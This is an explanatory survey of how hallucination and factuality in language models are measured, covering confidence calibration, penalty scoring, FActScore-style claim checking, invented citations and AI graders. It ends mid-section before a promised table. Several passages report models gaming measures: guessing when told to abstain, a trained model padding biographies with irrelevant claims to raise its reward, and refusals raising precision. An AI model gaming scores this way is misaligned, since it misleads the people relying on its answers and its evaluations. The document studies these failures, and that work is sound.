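| Model and source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, share of ten replies | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, stated with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
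| ChatGPT, stated with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, share of ten replies | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence had a lower error than the share of replies in every column. It is unclear from the paper whether the gaps were squared before averaging, so these figures may not be comparable with those of other studies. Asking for four guesses often helped a lot. Tian and colleagues took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

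Asking ChatGPT for four guesses instead of one lowered its confidence scores on average, but did not clearly make them more useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers are as a tester discards the least confident ones. On this measure, where 1 is best, ChatGPT rose only from 0.744 with one guess to 0.763 with four on SciQ, and fell from 0.545 to 0.455 on TruthfulQA.

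Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reached a gloomier conclusion a month later. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two openly available models on eight datasets, most of which required reasoning, such as arithmetic or working out dates. When simply asked for an answer and a confidence level, GPT-3.5 had an average ECE of 0.377 and GPT-4 had 0.180. The confidence levels were mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%, which Xiong and colleagues thought might imitate how people write about confidence. The average AUROC was 0.551 for GPT-3.5 and 0.627 for GPT-4, so the confidence levels were not much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

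Better prompts reduced the ECE, but sometimes only because the model got more answers right. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it got 93.6% right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, but its confidence scores could not help a user pick out the 6.4% of answers that were wrong.

Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than agreement among repeated answers, while Xiong and colleagues favoured agreement. Much of this apparent conflict disappears in Xiong and colleagues' own results for GPT-3.5, which include the prompt that asks for several guesses. That prompt had an average ECE of 0.178 over five datasets, compared with 0.187 for agreement among five answers. The prompt did better on law, business ethics and general knowledge, and agreement did better on arithmetic and dates. Agreement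 had the higher average AUROC, 0.730 against 0.652, but almost all of that lead came from arithmetic.

The choice of questions therefore explains most of the difference. Tian and colleagues tested recall of facts and said that their results might not extend to reasoning. Asking ChatGPT for several guesses with probabilities was a reasonable and easy way to check its facts in 2023, but a stated "95%" on its own was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

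Results on smaller models are also mixed. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting wrong answers on 17 datasets, using Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the smallest Llama model, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, while three methods based on agreement scored 0.68 or 0.69. But for question answering with the largest Qwen model, stated confidence scored slightly higher than all three, at 0.64 against 0.60 to 0.63. The models behind leading chatbots are far larger, so these figures may not apply to them.

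### How scoring rules reward guessing

A model may have good information about its own uncertainty and still guess, if guessing earns a better score. Suppose it knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has one chance in four of guessing each of the others. If it guesses, it can expect 10 more right answers and 30 wrong ones. Whether that beats saying "I don't know" 40 times depends on the cost of an error:

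| Points lost per error | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A guess is therefore worthwhile at any chance of being right when there is no penalty, but with a penalty of one point the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

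The size of the penalty can also change which model scores best. If Haas and colleagues had deducted one point per error on SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 would have scored 7 and Claude Opus 4 would have scored 3. If they had deducted three points, Claude Opus 4 would have scored about −30 and GPT-5 about −80.

Kalai and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why models still hallucinate after the later stages of training. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that saying "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers want high scores on such tests, so they have reason to tune their models to guess.

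If this is right, adding more hallucination tests won't solve the problem, because a model that admits uncertainty might do well on them but would still score below a guessing model on the many other tests. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the established benchmarks instead. Each question would instruct the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and would state that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted points for wrong answers.

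The instructions have to state the threshold because the penalty for errors determines whether a model should answer when it is, for example, 70% sure. If the threshold is explicit, a tester can vary it and check whether the model abstains more often as the penalty for errors rises. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. It is well suited to black-box testing because the tester needs neither word probabilities nor a stated confidence percentage from the model.

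The argument shows that developers have an incentive to encourage guessing, but not how strong its effect is. Kalai and colleagues did not test this by training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Earlier results suggest that developers still have considerable freedom, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined far more of SimpleQA's questions than GPT-4o did, although both companies were competing on much the same benchmarks. The incentive remains when chatbots can search, because a guess can still raise a model's accuracy score when the search finds nothing useful.

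Another criticism, made in *Innovation* (2026), is that Kalai and Vempala's earlier mathematical framework for pretraining has no notion of truth based on meaning. It counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents from which the training text comes, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper partly avoids this problem because it allows any set of plausible statements to count as errors, including only the false ones. It still assumes that the training text contains no errors, but Kalai and colleagues expect mistakes in real training text to make models less accurate.

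### Tests that penalise errors

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test that takes off a point for each wrong answer. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy or ambiguous ones. Models can't search for the answers, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

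Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues then calculate two main scores:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (all questions − correct)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. If the example model that knows 60 answers guesses at the rest, its index is 40 and its hallucination rate is 100%, because all 30 failures are wrong answers. If it abstains instead, its index is 60 and its hallucination rate is zero.

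At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with an index of 4.8, because it answered 36% correctly and made fewer errors. A model that answered only when it was more likely to be right than wrong would score above zero on average, so most of the models answered too often by this standard, though they were told to abstain when unsure.

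Jackson and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in the index. A program that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth at the launch. None of the models came close to this, and even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. The one-point penalty is also arbitrary, and it is the same for trivial and dangerous mistakes.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in April 2026 with an index of 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but an index of only 20, which implies that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 86%. By September, Artificial Analysis reported, GPT-6 Astra had reached an index of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67%.

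The newest results, from late 2026, are for version 1.1 of the test, so they may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy, 79%, and two versions of Gemini 4 the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A low hallucination rate is not evidence of broad knowledge. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that rarely gave a wrong answer when it couldn't give a correct one.

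Mainstream rankings have also begun to penalize errors, as Kalai and colleagues recommended. Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience separately from its general ranking of models, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists version 1.1 of the test as part of that ranking. A newer Artificial Analysis ranking includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. The original exam was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know".

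## Checking long answers claim by claim

Question sets suit answers that consist of a name, a date or a number. A single right-or-wrong mark works badly for longer answers, such as a biography of several paragraphs. Marking a mostly accurate biography wrong because of one bad date gives it the same score as an invented one, but marking it right leaves the error unrecorded.

Marking each sentence separately is still too coarse, because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of them mixed the two kinds. They therefore broke the text into atomic claims, which are short statements with one piece of information each that a reader can check separately.

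### How FActScore works

FActScore, published in May 2023, is the share of a text's atomic claims that a chosen source supports. Min and colleagues used biographies, because these consist mostly of specific statements rather than opinions, and checked them against English Wikipedia. They picked 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, drawing equally on five levels of fame and four regions of the world. The test then had three steps:

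1. The researchers asked each model to "Tell me a bio of" the person and set aside the replies in which it declined.
2. InstructGPT split every sentence into atomic claims, and human annotators corrected the result.
3. Freelance fact-checkers labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the person.

The score is a simple fraction, averaged over the biographies:

score of one biography = supported claims / all claims in the biography

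FActScore = average score of the biographies the model agreed to write

Suppose a chatbot writes that Marie Curie was a physicist who was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and discovered penicillin. That sentence contains five claims:

| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was a physicist | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Supported |
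| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes | Supported |
| Marie Curie discovered penicillin | Not supported |

If Wikipedia supports four of the five claims in a chatbot's biography, that biography scores 80%. If the next biography has 20 claims and Wikipedia supports eight, it scores 40%. The chatbot's FActScore is the average of the two scores, 60%. Every biography counts equally, so the FActScore differs from the share of all claims that are supported, which is 12 out of 25, or 48%. If the chatbot declines to write a third biography, its FActScore stays at 60%.

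Irrelevant claims count against the model. Many depend on an earlier mistake. For example, one biography wrongly listed a television show among a singer's appearances, and the fact-checkers marked the further claim that the program was a TV show as irrelevant.

Checking one biography cost about $4. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the model. They disagreed mostly about claims that were open to interpretation, such as whether someone who produced a single music video "was a producer".

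### The scores of 2023

Min and colleagues tested InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, which searches the web before it answers. In the last column below, every refusal scores zero.

| System | FActScore | Biographies written | Claims per biography | Score with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 85.8% | 34.7 | 50.0% |
| Perplexity AI | 71.5% | 90.7% | 40.8 | 64.9% |

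About half of ChatGPT's 16-point lead over InstructGPT disappears if refusals count as zero. Refusing is better than inventing a biography, but a model can raise its FActScore by declining to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the least known, much as accuracy on short questions had fallen for unpopular subjects. Perplexity's score dropped too, by half, even though every person had a Wikipedia page it could have copied.

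Claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. A biography usually opens with facts that appear often in the training text, such as nationality and profession, and an early mistake can lead to later ones. Tests with short answers miss errors that follow from earlier mistakes.

### The automatic version

Human checking was too expensive for routine use, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the text into claims. For each claim, a search program finds five relevant passages on the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model judges whether the claim is true. Some variants add a check that hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is, given the passages. This check can catch a model's biases. It rejected the false claim that the Canadian architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, which the other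 variants accepted, apparently because of his name.

The paper reports an error rate below 2%. This is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, not the share of claims the program misjudged, and it was that small only with the best variant for each system. A variant using LLaMA, an openly available model, with the additional check was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT but by 9.9 for Perplexity. With ChatGPT as the judge and no additional check, the error was 6.8 points for ChatGPT and 0.8 for Perplexity. A tester with a new chatbot would need human labels to know which variant to trust. Both variants ranked the three systems correctly, so they are safer for comparing models than for measuring how accurate one is.

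The overall error can also be small when many individual judgements are wrong. ChatGPT was better than the LLaMA version at identifying which of ChatGPT's claims were unsupported, but its overall estimate was worse. Most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, while the LLaMA version's mistakes in each direction largely cancelled out.

Min and colleagues used the automatic version to compare models on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. GPT-4 was about as precise as ChatGPT, but its biographies averaged 61 claims, compared with ChatGPT's 37, and it declined to write one slightly less often.

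### Wikipedia or the whole web

A claim that Wikipedia doesn't support may still be true. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and found evidence for three. If a tenth of all such claims were true, a score of 16% would rise to 24% at most. Gaps in Wikipedia therefore probably explain only a small part of ChatGPT's poor results on obscure people.

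Other researchers let the checking program search for evidence, so it can also check subjects other than biographies. One such program, *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, July 2023), extracts the claims from an answer, writes two Google search queries for each, and uses a language model to judge whether the results support the claim. For other tasks it uses different tools, such as Python code to check arithmetic.

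Chern and colleagues tested FacTool on 233 claims from 50 ChatGPT answers. It labelled 84% of them correctly with GPT-4 as the judge and 74% with ChatGPT. Since 76% of the claims were true, labelling every claim true would have scored higher than the ChatGPT version, but would have caught no false claims. FacTool often mislabelled claims even when it had found the relevant evidence. For instance, ChatGPT labelled as false the claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States, but cited as evidence that a man in San Francisco had created it.

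SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, applied the same idea to much longer answers. It came with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for long, factual answers on 38 topics. SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites vague ones so they make sense on their own, discards irrelevant ones and checks the rest with Google. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared SAFE's verdicts with human judgements of 786 claims from biographies. SAFE agreed with the human majority on 84% of the claims, while the automatic FActScore agreed on 70%, mainly because it had less information to draw on. But SAFE took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer. The paper's own method, which checks Wikipedia first and Google only if necessary, reached 89% agreement at less than a seventh of the cost.

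The choice of source still has a large effect on the scores. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked the same biographies against web search results and against the person's Wikipedia article. Using Wikipedia lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points and changed the ranking of the models. *FactAlign* (2024) had reported that replacing Google with Wikipedia in SAFE made very little difference, because the numbers of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93. A high correlation means that the two counts rise and fall together, which they can do even with a large, steady gap between them, but it is harder to reconcile with the change in ranking.

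Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Amatya and colleagues used web search to check biographies written by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found support for 35% of the claims. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, relied mainly on Wikipedia to check biographies by the same model and found support for 8%. The studies also used different lists of people and different checking programs, so the difference in sources may not explain the whole gap.

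Splitting an answer into claims also introduces variation. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that extracts only verifiable claims, twice on the same answers, and it produced identical lists for fewer than half of them. In *VeriFact* (2025), GPT-4o rated 57% of the claims extracted by SAFE as incomplete. *DecMetrics* (2025) proposes scoring the splitting step separately, for example by testing whether the atomic claims together contain everything in the original statement. *TriQua* (2026), another checking method, was tested mainly on the FActScore biographies because few other datasets have human labels for individual claims.

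### Short answers and missing facts

FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's claims that are supported. It doesn't account for what the model left out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Every statement is correct, so the omission doesn't lower the score.

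Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with five methods meant to make it more factual. FAITH was the extreme case, teaching the model to give very short answers. The resulting model averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography, against 12 for the model before this training, yet had the highest precision of all, 37%. On a set of more varied requests, its precision was either 10% or 78%, depending on whether answers without claims counted as zero or were left out.

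LongFact's scoring rule, F1@K, adds a measure of completeness. It assumes that a good answer should contain K supported facts:

recall = supported claims / K, but never more than 1

F1@K combines this recall with precision, using the same formula as word-overlap F1.

If K is 20, the sentence about Marie Curie has a precision of 0.8 but a recall of only 0.2, so its F1@20 is 0.32. An answer with 40 claims, half of them supported, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1@20 of 0.67. It scores higher despite containing 20 unsupported claims. That ranking may suit someone who wants thorough coverage, but not someone who intends to copy the text without checking it.

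F1@K is weak partly because testers often set K to the median number of claims in the answers of the models they are testing, which is a poor guide to how many facts a reader needs. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejected this estimate and reported the number of supported claims instead. Amatya and colleagues found that adding or removing models from the comparison could change F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. The measure also treats all facts alike, so an answer with 20 minor details can get full recall even if it omits the one thing the user asked about.

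Jafari and colleagues tried to measure missing facts directly. Their program collects documents about the subject, extracts a list of facts and has a language model rate each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. Recall is then the share of these facts that the answer covers, with important ones counting for more:

weighted recall = total weight of the covered facts / total weight of all the facts

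They tested six models on three sets of requests and concluded that models were substantially better at precision than at recall, though they covered important facts better than minor ones. Their unweighted figures support the first conclusion for biographies and for a varied set called LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The method also has the same problem with sources, because a fact that the search doesn't find can't be on the list.

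### Padding an answer with easy claims

A model can also raise its precision by adding statements that are almost certainly true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect score. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could easily score above 80% without conveying substantial knowledge.

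Their remedy, Core, is a filter between the splitting and checking steps. It starts from a list of things that are true of nearly everyone in the test, such as that the person exists and breathes. Each claim c then gets a weight for how surprising it is to someone who knows only these:

weight of c = −log P(c, given the obvious claims)

With natural logarithms, a claim has a weight of 0.1 if the obvious claims make it 90% probable, and 4.6 if they make it 1% probable. Core selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, provided that the truth of one claim in the set never guarantees the truth of another. It therefore leaves out "she was a pilot" if the set includes "she was the command module pilot of Apollo 11". Only the selected claims go on to the checking step.

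Core's main filter doesn't remove another kind of padding, claims that are informative but off-topic. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers they studied. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more varied requests. These drops are probably too large, because two of the researchers checked excluded claims by hand and judged only 55% of them irrelevant.

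Padding matters most when developers train models to raise such scores. The training method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* rewards a model for supported claims, and Amatya and colleagues found that the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims. They conclude that models exploit this weakness, citing irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies by the model they trained this way. That figure alone is weak evidence, because the rates for other models that answered at length were 36% to 46%. On the more varied requests, however, excluding irrelevant claims lowered this model's precision by 15 points, a larger drop than for any other model.

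### Invented references

References are especially easy to check, because a search can show whether a work with the given title, author and date exists. Chern and colleagues used FacTool to look up 186 ChatGPT-generated references in Google Scholar. Only 33 had the right title, authors and year. FacTool with GPT-4 classified 98% of the references correctly. GPT-4 without a search tool classified at most 45% correctly, because it accepted most of the false ones.

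In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers in April 2023, on subjects from Stonehenge to Brexit. They searched library catalogues, databases and publishers' websites for all 636 references in the papers. They counted a reference as real if its title and author matched or nearly matched those of an existing work, even if other details were wrong.

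In the same month, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, had GPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers with 115 references. Two researchers looked up each reference independently. These are the results of both studies:

| Study | Model | References | Invented | Real references with errors | Fully correct, of all references |
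|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 222 | 55% | 43% | about 26% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 414 | 18% | 24% | about 62% |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 115 | 47% | 87% | 7% |

The studies agree fairly well on how often GPT-3.5 invented references, but not on how often it got the details of real ones wrong. Much of the difference probably comes from which details they counted. Unlike Walters and Wilder, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for each work's identification number in PubMed, a database of medical literature, and more than 90% of those numbers were wrong.

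Invented references were hard to spot by eye because almost all the invented articles in Walters and Wilder's study named a real journal. GPT-4 invented 18% of the articles it cited, compared with 73% for GPT-3.5, and 8% of the books, compared with 23%. Both models invented 70% of the book chapters they cited, though there were only 33 chapters in all.

Invented references have since appeared in scientific papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a search of about 2.5 million biomedical papers found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, and that the rate rose after 2023. The total is about one in 31,000 of the references examined, and the search couldn't show that a chatbot had written any particular one. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, found more than 100 invented references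 in published papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

### Chatbots that search the web

A chatbot with a search engine can link to real pages, but the pages may not support what it writes. In 2023, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of Perplexity's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so readers could not use the presence of a citation to judge accuracy. Of 30 unsupported claims they examined closely, 13 each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. Others repeated a journalist's opinion as fact or came from search results about something else.

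Search has nevertheless reduced errors in newer models, according to their developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* uses the requests from FActScore and LongFact. On the FActScore biographies, gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, made errors in 1.0% of its claims with web browsing and 3.7% without it. On LongFact, the rate was about 1% either way. ChatGPT's 2023 score of 58.3% is not directly comparable, since the source and the method of checking can change a score by tens of points.

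OpenAI also measured errors in real ChatGPT conversations with browsing switched on. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of answers had at least one major error, compared with 12.9% and 20.6% for the older GPT-4o. The newer model also averaged more correct claims per answer (7.2 against 6.8), so it did not lower its error rate by writing less. Still, gpt-5-thinking's error rate in ordinary use was several times higher than on the two benchmarks.

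Chatbots still make mistakes in their references. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* reports a test in which GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong, half as many as GPT-4o. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, published in July 2026, tested the default version of the chatbot with questions based on guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons. The chatbot invented 195 of 2,736 references, or 7.1%, and fewer than half were correct in every detail. An earlier study found that the smaller GPT-4o mini invented 7.9% of 2,556 references, but it used different guidelines, prompts and browsing conditions, so the two figures are weak evidence of any improvement.

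## Experts and language models as graders

Checking an answer claim by claim requires a source that supports or contradicts each claim. This works less well when a good answer has to weigh several conditions and can take many forms, as with the question of which patients with thyroid cancer should receive radioactive iodine after surgery. Researchers therefore asked experts to grade such answers. Experts are slow and expensive, so in 2023 researchers increasingly used language models as graders too.

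### Physicians' grades for ChatGPT

Johnson, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Medical Responses*, asked 33 physicians in 17 specialties to write questions that had clear, uncontroversial answers in medical guidelines. One researcher entered every question into ChatGPT. The physician who wrote each question graded the answer from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (correct), which produced 180 graded answers. Two senior members of the team wrote another 104 questions, 44 on melanoma and immunotherapy and 60 on common conditions, and graded the answers.

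The median grade for all 284 answers was 5.5, between "nearly all correct" and "correct". The mean was lower, at 4.8, because some answers were badly wrong. Of the 180 answers to the physicians' questions, 39% received the top grade and 20% received a 1 or a 2. *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the study, describes a melanoma answer graded 1, in which ChatGPT assigned a tumour 1.2 mm deep to stage IA instead of IB.

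The senior researchers' two sets of questions raised the overall result, averaging 5.2 and 5.7, against 4.4 for the physicians' questions. Questions about common conditions may be easier, and the team graded these two sets later, when ChatGPT may have changed.

The team also asked ChatGPT 34 of the 36 worst-graded questions again after 8 to 17 days. The median grade rose from 2 to 4; 26 answers improved, seven stayed the same and one got worse. Johnson and colleagues suggested that updates and user feedback had improved the model. But ChatGPT's answers vary at random, so questions chosen for their bad answers will usually get better ones on a second attempt, even if the model hasn't changed. To rule this out, the team needed to repeat some of the well-answered questions too. Goodman and colleagues did so in a later comparison, asking GPT-4 all 44 melanoma and immunotherapy questions about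 90 days after the first round. The mean grade rose from 5.2 to 5.7, which is better evidence of improvement, though the same two researchers graded both rounds.

### Cohen's kappa

A single grade may reflect one doctor's standards. Researchers can check this by having two people grade the same answers independently and calculating Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

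A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two doctors grade 100 answers as right or wrong:

| | Doctor B: right | Doctor B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: right | 85 | 5 |
| Doctor A: wrong | 5 | 5 |

Two doctors agree on 90 of 100 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Each doctor calls 90 answers right. If they assigned those grades at random, they would both say "right" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both say "wrong" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If the doctors had instead agreed on 45 right answers and 45 wrong ones, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa can therefore be low because most answers get the same grade.

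On a six-point scale, plain kappa treats grades of 5 and 6 as the same level of disagreement as grades of 1 and 6, while weighted kappa counts smaller differences as partial agreement. For the accuracy of the 44 melanoma and immunotherapy answers, Johnson and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.3, and Goodman and colleagues reported a weighted kappa of 0.7. The weighting probably explains most of the difference, which would mean that the two doctors often chose different grades but seldom disagreed by much. The estimate of 0.3 is imprecise because there were so few answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.6. Agreement can't be measured for the 180 answers in the main set because each had only one grader.

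### Expectations and fluent prose

The physicians knew that ChatGPT had written the answers, so their opinions of it might have raised or lowered their grades. They also had no other answers to compare them with. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, from 2025, kept the six-point scale but had two physicians grade both ChatGPT-4o's answers and Google search results against published guidelines.

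Confident writing can also mislead graders. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave several models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels are not a neutral standard. Specialists grading answers in their own field may be harder to mislead than crowdworkers.

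Graders overlook factual errors even more easily when asked for a single grade for overall quality. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group rate answers from 1 to 5 and found that refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

### The judge trained for TruthfulQA

Human grading was also too slow for testing every new model on TruthfulQA, so Lin and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-3 to do it. They used about 22,400 examples, each with a question, an answer and a true-or-false label. About 6,900 of the answers were the benchmark's reference answers, and the rest were model answers that the researchers had graded. The resulting program, GPT-judge, matched the human grades on 90% to 96% of the answers from models left out of its training.

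GPT-judge also matched the researchers' grades on 89.5% of the answers written by their human participant. But 94% of those answers were true, so a program that labelled every answer true would have done better. An error rate of about 10% matters little when models differ by 30 percentage points, but it makes GPT-judge a poor tool for comparing models that are nearly always truthful.

It was also uncertain how well GPT-judge would handle unfamiliar kinds of answers. OpenAI's researchers used human graders for *WebGPT* (2021), which gave GPT-3 a web browser, because its answers were too unlike the ones GPT-judge had learned from. Other groups trained their own copies of GPT-judge from the published data, as *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes.

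### ChatGPT as a judge of summaries

With ChatGPT, researchers could write an instruction instead of training a model. The automatic version of FActScore and the yes-or-no prompt in SelfCheckGPT both work this way. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, March 2023) tested whether ChatGPT could tell if a summary was consistent with its source article. A summary that repeats an article's mistake passes this test, because the test measures agreement with the article rather than truth.

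In the first of three tasks, ChatGPT had to answer yes or no to whether summaries from six datasets were consistent. In some datasets, about 90% of the summaries were, so a judge could be right about 90% of the time by always answering yes. Luo and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent summaries that the judge accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects. Always answering yes scores 50% on this measure. ChatGPT scored between 61% and 83% when told to reason step by step, and beat all the earlier automatic methods on three of the six datasets.

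On five datasets, ChatGPT accepted more than 95% of the consistent summaries but was much worse at rejecting inconsistent ones. Its balanced accuracy of 61.4% on one of them, Polytope, implies that it caught fewer than 28% of the inconsistent summaries. Luo and colleagues suspected that it relied on how similar a summary's wording was to the article's. One article reported that half of a company's income came from welfare recipients, and ChatGPT accepted a summary that left out "half of".

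ChatGPT did better when it could compare two summaries. In the second task, it picked the consistent summary in 85.2% of 373 pairs, slightly more often than the 83.9% reported for people. It also chose correctly, and for the right reason, when the summary without "half of" appeared beside an accurate one. A tester checking a single answer has no accurate version to compare it with, so the yes-or-no results are a better guide to that situation.

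The third task was to rate consistency from 1 to 10. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.70 on one dataset and 0.49 on another, higher than those of earlier methods. But ChatGPT did not always apply the definition it was given. It gave 1 out of 10 to a short summary that three experts had rated fully consistent, saying that the summary left out details.

### HaluEval

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, built a much larger test of whether models can recognize hallucinations. It has 35,000 examples. ChatGPT generated the false material for 30,000 of them, divided equally between question answering, dialogue and summarization, in a process called sampling-then-filtering:

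1. In the sampling step, ChatGPT received a question, its right answer and some relevant facts, and had to write a plausible wrong answer. The instructions described ways to go wrong, such as misunderstanding the question or contradicting the facts. ChatGPT did this twice, once with all the instructions in a single message and once with the instructions spread over a conversation.
2. In the filtering step, ChatGPT saw both wrong answers and had to choose the better one. Li and colleagues kept its choice because it was likely to be harder to detect.

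For example, one question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The correct answer is Conservative, but the generated answer is Labour.

The other 5,000 examples are ChatGPT's own replies to general requests. Three people labelled each reply, and the majority decided. They found hallucinations in 977 replies, or 19.5%. Li and colleagues had selected the requests for which three ChatGPT replies differed most, expecting hallucinations to be common there, so this figure is not ChatGPT's usual hallucination rate.

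To test a model, they showed it either the right version or the false one, chosen at random, and asked whether it contained a hallucination. For the general requests, they showed the labelled reply. These are some of the accuracy scores, with a program that always answers "no" for comparison:

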